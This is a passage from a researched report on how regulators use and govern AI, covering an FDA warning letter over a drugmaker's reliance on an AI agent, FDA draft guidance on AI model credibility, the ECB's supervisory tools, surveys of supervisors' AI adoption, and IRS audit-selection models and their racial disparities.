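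Investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her.

The FDA based its objections on two existing regulations. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under 21 CFR 211.100, a manufacturer must have written procedures for controlling production, and the FDA cites this section as requiring process validation. Neither regulation mentions AI, and Purolea would also have broken 211.22(c) if it had copied its specifications from a website without checking them.

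Purolea had already stopped making drugs. The FDA told it that if it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, any output or recommendation must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. Companies can therefore still use AI, and a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean the agency was against it.

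Earlier FDA warning letters that mentioned AI concerned products that contained it. In *When AI Meets CGMP* (2026), the consultancy ProPharma thinks this letter may be one of the first to object to the use of AI in drug manufacturing itself. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0* also highlights the letter's separate section on "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing". The duty to review documents already existed, and the FDA has now spelled out that it covers documents written by AI agents.

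Having a person clear the agents' documents would have solved only part of Purolea's problem. A competent reviewer can spot a wrong specification by reading it. But the agents' advice also left out process validation, and a reviewer would notice that only if they already knew the law required it, which the owner did not. The FDA seems to have recognised this, because it also told her to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation if production resumed.

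The case is good evidence of what the FDA expects, but it is weak evidence of how AI affects drug manufacturing. The story about the agent rests on the owner's account, and the FDA redacted details of the tool, so outsiders can't check what it would have advised. A company with insects in its building and untested ingredients would probably have had poor quality control even without AI.

### The draft guidance on AI evidence

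Larger companies use AI for more ambitious work, such as predicting how patients will respond to a drug. The FDA received more than 500 drug and biological product submissions with AI components between 2016 and January 2025. That month it published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), on how companies should show that their AI models are credible.

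The draft applies when a model produces information to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery. It also doesn't cover AI used for internal workflows, allocating resources or writing submissions, unless that use affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

The health department's database still listed the FDA guidance as a draft in late July 2026, and no final version seems to have come out since. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules. Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, said in BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" for AI. She did not expect Makary's departure to change the agency's policy on companies' use of AI.

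The FDA proposes seven steps and illustrates the first three with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed as an inpatient for 24 hours of observation after taking it. The company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home.

The company first states the question the model will help answer: which participants are at low risk and don't need inpatient monitoring? It then defines the "context of use", meaning what the model does and what other evidence the company will use to answer the question. Here the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and the company uses no other evidence to decide who needs inpatient monitoring.

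The third step is to assess the risk, which depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high for Drug A, so the overall risk is high. The FDA contrasts this with a camera system that checks how full each vial of another drug is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequences are serious. But the manufacturer also independently measures a representative sample from each batch. This lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

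In the fourth step, the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible, with more detail and stricter standards when the risk is higher. The plan describes the model, the data used to develop it and how it was trained. It also explains how the company will test the model on independent data, such as data from a different clinical trial, and report the results with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the company should test how well the two perform together, because good results from the model alone don't show that the person will use it well.

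The company then carries out the plan and reports the results and any departures from it. In the seventh step, the company or the FDA decides whether the model is good enough for its purpose. If it isn't, the company can bring in other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add data or safeguards, change its approach, or abandon that use. When a model stays in use, for example in a factory, the company should keep monitoring it and retest it if its performance may have changed. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with it early.

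The Drug A example is similar to the FDA's own inspection pilot. In both, a model helps identify who is at low risk and can have less scrutiny. Wrongly labeling a site low-risk is probably less dangerous than wrongly labeling a trial participant, because an investigator still visits the site and can stay longer, although a bad factory can harm many patients. The visit is a weaker safeguard than the vial measurements, which cover every batch, because it only checks sites the AI has already picked. The FDA could fairly ask for more evidence if a company offered 46 mostly good outcomes, all from cases its own model had selected.

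### How the FDA's own practice compares

The table compares the main duties in the draft with what the FDA has made public about Elsa.

| What the FDA proposes for companies | What the FDA has made public about Elsa |
|---|---|
| State the question and the AI's exact role | General uses, such as searching and summarising, but not Elsa's role in particular decisions |
| Assess the risk of a wrong decision | No risk assessment |
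| Describe the model and its data | An outline of how Elsa retrieves information, and an assurance that it does not train on companies' data |
| Test the model on independent data and report the results | The existence of an internal test, REN Bench, but no results |
| Test how well people and the AI perform together | An assurance that staff verify inputs, analysis and outputs, but no evidence of how well they do it |
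| Monitor the model and retest it after important changes | No comparison of Elsa before and after the move from Claude to Gemini |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA. Companies would give their evidence to the agency, often in confidence, rather than to the public, and the FDA may have similar evidence about Elsa in its own files. If a company used AI the way the FDA uses Elsa every day, the draft would also exempt many of those uses because they involve internal workflows or drafting. But the exemption doesn't cover uses that affect patient safety, and a summary of side effects could affect patients if a reviewer relies on it when deciding whether to recommend approval.

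The statement on staff checks that Hogan Lovells quotes suggests that the FDA's policy holds its own staff to the same principle as Purolea. Investigators could check Purolea's compliance by visiting the firm, asking for its records and questioning the owner, but the FDA has not published an independent check of how its own staff use Elsa.

Fakhouri argues for more openness partly on practical grounds. She told BioPharma Dive that if companies knew what the AI assistant would be doing, they could label and organise their data to suit both the assistant and the reviewer. She expects the agency to become more open over time, but only if someone in its leadership wants it to.

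## Bank supervisors' AI tools in Europe and worldwide

The European Central Bank (ECB) has described its AI tools in more detail than the FDA has described Elsa, but its accounts also give no error rates. The ECB and national authorities together supervise banks in the euro area, checking that they have enough capital, sound loans and competent managers. Much of this work is reading documents in many languages.

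By 2024 the ECB had built 14 applications and platforms in three years, with more than 3,500 users, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*.

### What the ECB's tools do

Agora is a shared store of data about banks that lets supervisors combine figures from several sources without copying and pasting between systems. The ECB also wants staff to be able to query it in plain English, but its accounts differ on whether they already can. Hoppe (2025) wrote in May, in *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, that users could already "chat" with their data. In October, Machado (2025), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision* that this was coming soon. Perhaps only some staff had it by then. Such queries are risky because a wrong total looks just like a right one. If the software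 misinterprets "late" and leaves out some overdue loans, only someone who knows roughly what the figure should be will notice.

Athena searches and analyses text. During an on-site inspection, a bank hands over many documents, often in its national language, and Athena translates them into English. The inspectors choose which documents to examine and give Athena a list of questions, which a generative model answers from those documents, showing its exact sources. As with Elsa, omissions in the answers are harder to spot than wrong citations.

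Medusa helps supervisors follow up on problems by bringing together the faults they have recorded at banks and the measures they have told banks to take. An inspector who finds careless mortgage lending can search the related documents and run statistics on them, which should make it easier to treat banks with the same fault alike.

Navi draws the ownership and funding links between firms as a network. Suppose three companies each want to buy 4% of a bank, and one family controls all three. They may look like three small investors in a spreadsheet, but Navi's diagram links them all to the family, which would hold 12%. Supervisors can also filter the diagram to show only owners above a certain percentage, though a filter set at 5% could hide all three companies. When an investment fund gets into trouble, Navi can show which banks have links to it.

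Delphi is an early-warning tool that puts market indicators and news about each bank on one dashboard. By October 2025, Machado was describing it as covering social media too. Supervisors have reason to monitor what people are saying, because even a false rumour can start a run on a bank. But staff will stop reading the alerts if most are false alarms, and neither Hoppe nor Machado reports how many are.

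The ECB says less about OSICredit, which may delegate more to software than any of these tools. Inspectors use it to examine a bank's loans. A single mortgage portfolio can have millions of debtors, so inspectors can open only a sample of the files, and OSICredit can use machine learning to pick out those of particular interest. It therefore also affects which loans go unread, unless inspectors add some files at random.

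European supervisors also have more than 100 software robots for repetitive tasks, such as helping to calculate how much extra capital the ECB expects a bank to hold. Hoppe reports that the robots make these tasks up to 15 times faster.

### Assessing a proposed director

Most of the ECB's supervisory decisions are about whether a candidate for a bank's board or certain other key posts is "fit and proper" for the job. Supervisors make these decisions with the help of Heimdall, a tool that the ECB launched in July 2022 and that came into wide use in late 2023.

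The bank submits a questionnaire about the candidate through an online portal. Heimdall then translates it into English, compares it with a set of evaluation criteria and flags possible problems. The ECB said at the launch that the software read text using pre-defined rules (Malay Mail, 2022), so it was probably closer to rule-based automation than to a chat assistant.

If a candidate already chairs two companies and mentions an old court case, Heimdall might highlight both passages, but supervisors at the ECB and the national authority have to decide whether the candidate would have enough time for the bank and whether the case matters. They can search past assessments and compare the candidate with people in similar posts elsewhere. They might approve the appointment on condition that the candidate stops chairing one of the companies. The portal then automatically informs the bank and lets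 it follow up on the condition.

"Heimdall does not decide", Machado told his audience, and the published description supports him. But the tool does affect where supervisors look, since they will naturally spend more time on the passages it highlights. It also works from documents the bank has submitted, so if a candidate left out a court case, Heimdall cannot flag it and a supervisor has to learn of it some other way.

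Supervisors have good reasons to stop the software at this point. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, notes that licensing standards are mostly qualitative, which makes it hard to define a right answer for an AI to learn. Rejections also attract intense scrutiny, so the supervisor needs clear reasons. Of the 110 regulators that answered the report's question about fit and proper checks, seven had fully deployed AI for them and ten were piloting or developing it.

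The ECB has published one measured effect. Fit and proper assessments took 109 days in 2023 and 97 days in 2024, and Hoppe says Heimdall contributed to this 11% fall. The timing is consistent with that, because Heimdall came into wide use between the two periods. But the number and difficulty of cases may also have changed, and Hoppe doesn't separate the effects of those changes from Heimdall's. An assessment still takes more than three months, so reading the questionnaire was probably never the main cause of delay.

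Hoppe also says Heimdall makes decisions more consistent, but gives no figure. To judge quality, we would need to know how many of its flags turned out to matter and how many unsuitable candidates it missed. In private, banks complain about the ECB's technology, citing mistakes, glitchy interfaces and slow decisions, according to *AI Principles*, a newsletter article by ecbwatch on the speech.

### The ECB's principles for its own AI

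Machado's main principle is that AI supports supervisors' judgement and does not replace it. He considers "wrong but confident" answers dangerous in supervision, so the ECB ties its systems to authoritative sources and wants the evidence one click away. It relies on training and a habit of challenging one another to keep staff from losing their skills. As more banks use AI to write their submissions, supervisors are supposed to sample the raw data and question anything that looks too neat. Every use of AI, including a prototype, must first undergo an internal operational risk assessment.

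Machado said that a tool's reasoning must always be readily available to supervisors, whether it is flagging a risk or proposing a paragraph for a letter. This is the hardest promise to keep. Athena's citations show which page an answer came from but not why the model selected that page over another, and a language model's own explanation of its reasoning may not be accurate.

Ecbwatch notes that bias is missing from Machado's list of risks and raises the possibility that it is irrelevant to the ECB's tools. Bias could be relevant to Heimdall, which processes information about individuals. For example, if Heimdall translated some languages worse than others, candidates from some countries might attract more false flags.

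The ECB asks banks for similar controls. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision already used AI. He told banks to make clear who is accountable for AI-driven decisions and to have risk managers, compliance staff and internal auditors challenge those decisions. He argued that a bank doesn't truly control a model if it can't meaningfully explain why the model behaves as it does. A bank has to satisfy its supervisor on these points, but the controls Machado described for the ECB's own tools are internal.

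### How many supervisors use AI

Surveys of supervisors give very different figures for AI adoption. The trade publication Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* puts the share using AI in 2026 at about three quarters. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in their paper for S&P Global, cite a 2025 survey in which only 2% of authorities had widespread generative AI. These figures can both be right, because the first covers AI use in general and the second only widespread use of generative AI.

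Three other surveys help explain the difference. The BIS stocktake surveyed 42 authorities about generative AI between January and March 2025. Twelve were using it for supervision, and another 20 were experimenting with it or developing tools. One authority was working on a tool to read the minutes of bank board meetings and estimate how far each director dominated the discussion. Most of the twelve let staff decide whether to use the tools, and only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. All 42 belonged to an informal network on suptech, so they were probably keener on these tools than the average authority.

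*Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a BIS study published in November 2025, used older data from the survey behind the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024*. Its sample covered 112 authorities in 97 countries, but only 76 answered the optional question about AI, and five of those had deployed it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, surveyed 130 regulators and asked them to place themselves on a scale from "very limited" through "exploring", "piloting" and "scaling" to "transforming".

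| Source | When | Authorities | Established use | Any activity, including exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambacorta and colleagues | 2024 | 76 | 7% have deployed AI | 41% |
| BIS | January–March 2025 | 42 | 29% use generative AI | 76% |
| Fernández and colleagues | 2025 | 148 | 2% have sustained deployment of generative AI | 64% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025–January 2026 | 130 | About 20% are scaling AI or transforming their work with it | 92% |
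| Central Banking | 2026 | 35 | Not reported | 74% (any AI use) |

An authority where a few people summarise news articles with a chat assistant would count as an AI user in Central Banking's survey, which covered where authorities applied AI and included an option for no use. Summarising was the most common application. In the survey of 148 authorities, the same authority would probably fall under pilots or limited deployment, each of which accounted for 16%. It would be among the 2% only if it had "sustained deployment with continuous improvement". That survey question covered only generative AI, whereas Central Banking counted every kind.

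Central Banking's figure also comes from a very small sample, in which each institution accounts for almost three percentage points. Central Banking reports a rise from 24.2% in 2025 to "more than 75%", although its own numbers give 74.3%. Its *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* reports that the 2025 benchmark covered 33 institutions, so the rise is roughly from eight users to 26. Some of the rise may be due to different institutions taking part.

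Other evidence points to a slower increase. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) reports that 30% of authorities in emerging and developing economies were piloting AI tools or making limited use of them, up from 17% in 2024. Together, these findings suggest that most supervisors now use AI for something, but few depend on it for a core part of their work.

### How far behind the banks are they?

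The gap in AI use between supervisors and the firms they supervise also depends on the measure. Fernández and colleagues compare the 30% of financial institutions that claimed to have fully deployed generative AI with 2% of supervisors, a ratio of 15 to one. If we include limited deployment, the figures are 73% and 18%, or about four to one. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of firms and 20% of regulators described their use of AI as advanced, a ratio of two to one.

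That twofold gap is an average across very different groups. Fintechs, which are technology-based financial firms, made up more than half of the Cambridge survey's industry sample, and 47% of them reported advanced use, compared with 30% of traditional institutions such as banks. Among regulators, 33% of those in advanced economies reported advanced use, compared with 10% in emerging and developing ones. Regulators in advanced economies were therefore about as likely to report advanced use as traditional institutions worldwide. These are self-assessments by volunteers, and a regulator and a bank may mean different things by "scaling", but they suggest that the gap is widest in poorer countries and with newer firms.

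The obstacles supervisors most often reported to the BIS were old IT systems, data security and a lack of technical skills. These problems reinforce one another. Many AI tools run most easily on cloud services, where an outside company provides the computers, but supervisors hold confidential information about banks and are wary of putting it there. In the Cambridge survey, 46% of regulators used no cloud provider, compared with 14% of firms. An authority that keeps everything on its own ageing computers needs skilled people to make AI work on them, and 47% of regulators named a shortage of talent as a constraint.

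Fernández and colleagues cite the BIS study's finding that authorities using public cloud services were about 47% more likely to have working AI tools. This is weak evidence that using the cloud leads authorities to adopt AI. Only 45 authorities answered the study's question about cloud services, and five of them used a public cloud. Authorities may also move to the cloud because they have already decided to use AI.

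Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with formal strategies for digital transformation, data and suptech used about 20 more suptech applications on average than those without. Having a dedicated suptech unit was the factor most strongly associated with putting more tools into use. These are correlations, and authorities with plenty of money and support from senior leaders probably find it easier to have both a strategy and the tools.

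Some of the delay is deliberate rather than a failure. A bank can profit from a tool that is right most of the time, but a supervisor may have to defend a decision in court. Fernández and colleagues point out that the need to explain decisions and defend them legally limits which models supervisors can use.

More worryingly, only 24% of authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. They could start without adopting any AI themselves, by adding questions to the returns that banks already file.

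### The same few suppliers

Supervisors and banks buy from many of the same companies. In the Cambridge survey of firms, AI vendors and regulators, 69% of respondents used a model from OpenAI, including 76% of the financial industry and 48% of regulators. Google's models came second in the industry at 57%, and 22% of regulators used them. Almost a quarter of regulators used no such models, and about 63% of the rest used OpenAI's.

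Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* described the 69% as respondents who "rely on" OpenAI, which overstates the finding. Respondents could name several suppliers, and the survey counted a firm that tried a model for one small task the same as a firm that ran its customer service on it. The figures are also about a year old, and the market changes quickly. Still, they show that one company's failure, price rise or change of terms could affect many banks and their supervisors at once, which is a separate risk from correlated errors.

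An agency can lose an AI supplier for reasons unrelated to finance, as the FDA did when it had to move Elsa from Claude to Gemini. Machado warned banks in 2026 that generative AI often comes from a small number of providers. He told them to reduce their dependence on cloud companies' proprietary technology and to keep tested alternatives ready for critical services. The same advice would suit a supervisor whose inspectors depend on Athena. Neither Machado nor Hoppe names the model Athena uses or describes a fallback.

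Few authorities can see the wider problem. In the Cambridge survey, 18% of authorities collected data on the industry's dependence on outside AI suppliers, and 5% tracked whether AI was making markets move together.

### Should supervisors use agents?

According to Reuters, the Cambridge report says regulators must adopt agentic AI to match the systems they oversee. Reuters describes agentic AI as AI that can act without human oversight. The main reasons for adopting it are speed and volume. More than half of the firms surveyed were at least piloting agents, and the report argues that AI now produces more code than people can properly review. Using the technology may also help supervisors understand it, as ecbwatch thinks the ECB's experiments have done.

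Some early evidence suggests that agents can help. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that it now uses an agent to identify high-risk categories at supervised firms and suggest next steps to analysts. The bank said this cut a review from a week to less than a day and raised issues that staff working by hand might have missed. The account doesn't name the bank or include the number of false alarms, and analysts still decide what to do.

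In a more cautious chapter of the Cambridge report, which summarises their work for the G20, World Bank staff describe a consensus among authorities in emerging and developing economies that AI should add to supervisors' judgement without replacing it. Supervisors should keep the final say and be able to explain their reasons, and relying too heavily on AI could severely harm supervision. The BIS stocktake reports that inaccurate output and staff's reluctance to accept the tools were already the main difficulties with simple uses, and predicts that both will get worse as the uses become more complex.

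Speed is a convincing reason to use AI agents for some supervisory jobs and a weak one for others. Fraud can move through thousands of accounts in minutes, so a supervisor who reads about it the next morning is too late. When a bank proposes a new director, there is time for someone to read the file. Many authorities will not face this choice for some time. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said at the report's launch that authorities in emerging markets often lack the data and skills to build AI into their work, and an agent would need both.

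## How tax authorities use AI to choose whom to audit

A tax authority will never look closely at most of its taxpayers, whereas a bank supervisor can get to know every large bank it oversees. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, counted about 148 million individual US tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits, or about one for every 190 returns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that people and companies fail to pay $688 billion in tax on time each year, mostly because they report too little. Auditing honest taxpayers leaves less time to find false returns.

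### From tax return to audit

The IRS's traditional scoring method starts with random audits. Its National Research Program examines a random sample of returns almost line by line to estimate how common each kind of error is across all returns. The IRS uses the results to build a scoring formula called the Discriminant Index Function. A higher score means that an audit is more likely to be worthwhile, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection Models* (2025), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). In audit programmes that rank returns this way, examiners review the selected returns and decide which items to question. The random audits also reveal errors the formula misses in returns that looked safe, a check the FDA can't get from its one-day inspections.

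Officials have much less to do with selecting audits of the earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up the wages of low- and middle-income workers. *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the IRS selects them. A system called the Dependent Database checks each return against a set of rules and might flag one if, for example, custody or birth records contradict a parent's claim for a child. A model then scores and ranks the flagged returns, and the IRS automatically audits from the top of the list until it reaches its planned number.

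Software called the Dependent Database selected 264,577 of the 326,850 audits that the responsible division carried out in the 2022 fiscal year. An official still decides the outcome of each audit. The division does all its audits by post and usually withholds the credit until the audit ends.

GAO found that the scoring model the IRS used from 2009 until 2024 could give a lower risk score to a return that broke all the same rules as another return, plus some more. Averaging can cause this. If one warning sign scores 0.9 and a weaker one scores 0.5, a return with both averages 0.7, which is less than a return with only the stronger sign. Some other risk scores in the system differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

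A bigger problem is how the IRS uses past results to plan future audits. It judges its selection largely by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the return as it was. If a taxpayer never answers the audit letter, the IRS withholds the refund and counts the audit as a change. Between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits closed without a reply each year from 2017 to 2022. Some of those people had probably moved house or couldn't understand the letter. The IRS may therefore end up selecting people who are unlikely to answer rather than people who owe money.

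IRS officials acknowledged that some people who don't reply are probably eligible for the credit, but said earlier research had not suggested there were many. The replacement model, introduced in 2024, had a lower no-change rate in its pilot, but a high share of the audits it selected ended without a reply or without enough evidence from the taxpayer, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. GAO suggested calculating the rate with and without these cases.

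The IRS has also begun using AI to help choose the sample for its research audits. It can sample some groups more heavily than others as long as every return has a known chance of selection, because statisticians can correct for the difference. But if the AI left some returns out altogether, the IRS would lose its independent check on them. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) found that the documentation of these models was incomplete. By August 2025, the IRS had filled in most of what was missing, but had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

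### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a tax authority receives 1,000,000 returns and 2% of them, or 20,000, are seriously wrong. Its model catches 70% of the bad returns and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 14,000 bad returns and 49,000 good ones, so only 22% of the flagged returns are bad, and it misses 6,000 bad returns.

This happens because there are 49 good returns for every bad one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the good ones produces many false flags. If a share p of returns is bad, and the model flags a share s of the bad returns and a share f of the good ones, the share of flags that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). Catching every bad return would raise the share of correct flags from 22% to only 29%. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 1% of good returns would raise it to 59%.

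The model in this example is still useful, because the returns it flags are 11 times as likely to be bad as returns picked at random (22% versus 2%). An authority with the staff for 5,000 audits can start with the highest scores, where more of the returns should be bad. The danger is that officials will treat a flag as evidence of cheating. A 22% chance that a return is bad is a good reason to ask for receipts, but not to demand money.

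### The racial gap in audits

Elzayn and colleagues, a team that included IRS and Treasury economists, found that Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, even though the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. The Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits, by contrast, used nationality.

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first, a weighted average, counts someone with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second, a regression, measures how steeply the audit rate rises with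 the estimated probability. It gave a gap of 1.34 points.

The weighted average underestimates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, because it attributes some of their audits to non-Black taxpayers. The regression overestimates the gap if people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits for other reasons, such as low income. The researchers checked both conditions on about 2.5 million returns matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

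Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers is among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The audit rate was about 3.0% for Black claimants and 1.0% for other claimants. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, but by the researchers' main calculation this explains only about a fifth of the overall gap. The amount of tax that people underreport doesn't explain the gap either, since Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported by similar amounts.

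To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used the results of nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They simulated different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit while keeping the total number of audits the same. Some simulations ranked returns by the errors the audits had found, which no tax authority could know in advance, while others used a model's predictions.

| How the simulation ranks EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
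|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, for comparison | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Credits wrongly claimed, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Credits wrongly claimed, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the target changes from wrongly claimed credits to all underreported tax. The EITC claimants who underreport the most tax are typically people with substantial business income who hide enough of it to appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately non-Black. A model that targets only wrongly claimed credits ranks them low because most of what they owe is tax on the hidden income. It prioritizes returns with mistakes about children, which are more common among Black claimants. The researchers didn't investigate why, but suggest that the rules are a likely factor. For example,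 someone who lives with a partner and helps support the partner's child often can't claim for that child unless the couple marry.

The model's mistakes seem to widen the gap. Ranking by predicted credit errors produces a gap of 1.75 points, compared with 1.08 points when ranking by actual credit errors. One possible reason is that birth records are more often missing the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns, which makes it harder for a father to show that his claim is valid.

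A tax authority also has to decide whether its model should predict if a return contains any error or how many dollars the error is worth. This choice affects how audits are distributed between rich and poor taxpayers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest, although the highest earners misreported most often and auditing them recovered the most money on average. Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap in audit rates comes largely from which kind of error the IRS looks for, and not from the choice between predicting errors and predicting dollars.

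The IRS had practical reasons for looking at credits. The government estimates that about a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and checking them by post is cheap. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Changing the target would therefore make EITC audits nearly ten times as expensive, although the researchers estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

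The researchers could not publish the details of the IRS's own model, so the simulations use one they built with largely the same data. The simulations also leave out some possible aims of an audit programme, such as deterring people from cheating. But the main result holds for several other years between 2010 and 2018, and the IRS (2023) said in a letter to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that its own research had confirmed the general findings.

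The IRS made its own policy decision to put wrongly claimed credits ahead of other errors, which Congress does not require. Checking the model's accuracy against the target the IRS had chosen would not have shown that a different target reversed the gap.

### What the IRS changed

In the same letter, Daniel Werfel, then IRS commissioner, promised to cut audits by mail of the EITC and similar credits. He also said that the IRS had changed how its risk scoring treated information about where children live, and that it would test two new ways of selecting cases. In *Prepared Remarks* to a Treasury advisory committee, Werfel (2023) added that the IRS would use estimates of race to study past audits but never to choose new ones.

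The division responsible for these credits started 53% fewer EITC audits in fiscal year 2024 than in 2023, down from 183,607 to 86,521, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). Far fewer Black taxpayers therefore receive an audit letter, but the cut does not by itself make selection fairer. If the IRS halved the audit rates of 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to face an audit.

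The new scoring model and the two pilots are more relevant to fairness. One pilot is a machine-learning model that could replace the Dependent Database's rules. In the other, which began in August 2024, the IRS examines business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or similar credits, which tests the study's main suggestion. As of May 2025, the IRS had no results from either pilot. TIGTA also found that the IRS had not set a measurable goal for reducing the gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

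### Newer models without a comparison

Some of the IRS's newer models look for unusual relationships between the figures on current returns instead of learning from past audits. For example, they may flag a company whose expenses seem too high for its sales. This can reveal kinds of tax avoidance that no past audit has found. But an unusual return isn't necessarily wrong, since the company may have had a bad year.

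TIGTA examined models for individuals, companies and large partnerships. One model suggests the three items most worth checking on an individual's return, and examiners and their managers can change them. It replaced a manual step, and the IRS estimates that moving 14 employees from that step to auditing could add $26.1 million in tax assessments a year. That estimate covers only the benefit of freeing up staff and doesn't measure whether the model's suggestions are better than the employees' were.

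Another model, for selecting which individuals to audit, raised more tax per hour of work in its pilot but also had a higher no-change rate, meaning that a larger share of its audits found nothing. For example, if one method finds $1,000 in each of 60 out of 100 audits and another finds $5,000 in each of 30, the second raises two and a half times as much money but puts 70 people through an audit that finds nothing, instead of 40. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model. Officials have to judge how much extra revenue would justify auditing more honest people, because further testing cannot settle that question.

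The IRS had no specific data on audit results for the company model, which had been in use since March 2021. It had used the partnership model to help select 82 large partnerships by April 2024, but those audits were still open. TIGTA concluded that the IRS had no adequate process for showing whether its models did better than the methods they replaced.

The IRS did some useful testing before introducing the models, including pilots with random samples and control groups for the models covering individual taxpayers. That is better evidence than the FDA has published for its inspection pilot. Monitoring after the models were introduced was weaker, which matters because a model can get worse when tax law or taxpayers' behaviour changes. The IRS agreed to plan regular measurement of the models' performance, if it had the staff.

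### More AI and fewer people

In 2025 the IRS lost many of its AI staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that between January and May, the IRS's research unit, which builds many of its models, lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three quarters of its staff, and the office that buys AI tools and services lost over 40% in May and June. The IRS later rehired some of the people it had dismissed, but a hiring freeze stopped it from replacing the rest, and it moved many of its remaining AI specialists to other work.

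The IRS planned to use more AI. Its internal list of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, partly because the agency was adding older tools it had not listed before. Of the 126, 43 were for checking compliance and detecting fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. GAO found that the list left out several AI tools for building criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency.

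Losing auditors also affects the models. One official said the IRS might abandon a model for choosing returns to audit because it might not have the people to do the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would mean less data for training new models and updating old ones. If the models get worse, the remaining auditors will waste more time on honest taxpayers. The IRS could partly prevent this by continuing its random audits even as it cuts others.

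GAO reports that in most of the compliance tools, AI produces a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to go ahead. This may not hold for most audits, because a single system, the Dependent Database, automatically selected more than 260,000 of them in a year. AI agents that also investigated cases and drafted letters would take delegation further, and the IRS would have fewer people to check their work. In August 2025 the Treasury told its IT departments to start using approved AI tools immediately, while the IRS had not identified the AI skills it lacked. The IRS has since agreed to identify them, and in February 2026 it brought back expert reviews for its high-impact AI uses.

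### Australia's audit and Britain's letters

Australia's national audit office rated the Australian Taxation Office's (ATO) arrangements for governing, designing and monitoring AI as "partly effective" in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (ANAO, 2025). The ATO had 43 AI models in use, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. The auditors' seven recommendations included clarifying who was accountable, reviewing risk controls and bringing the way the office builds models into line with its own ethical principles. The ATO (2025) accepted all seven. The rating concerns how the office manages its models and doesn't show that they pick the wrong taxpayers.

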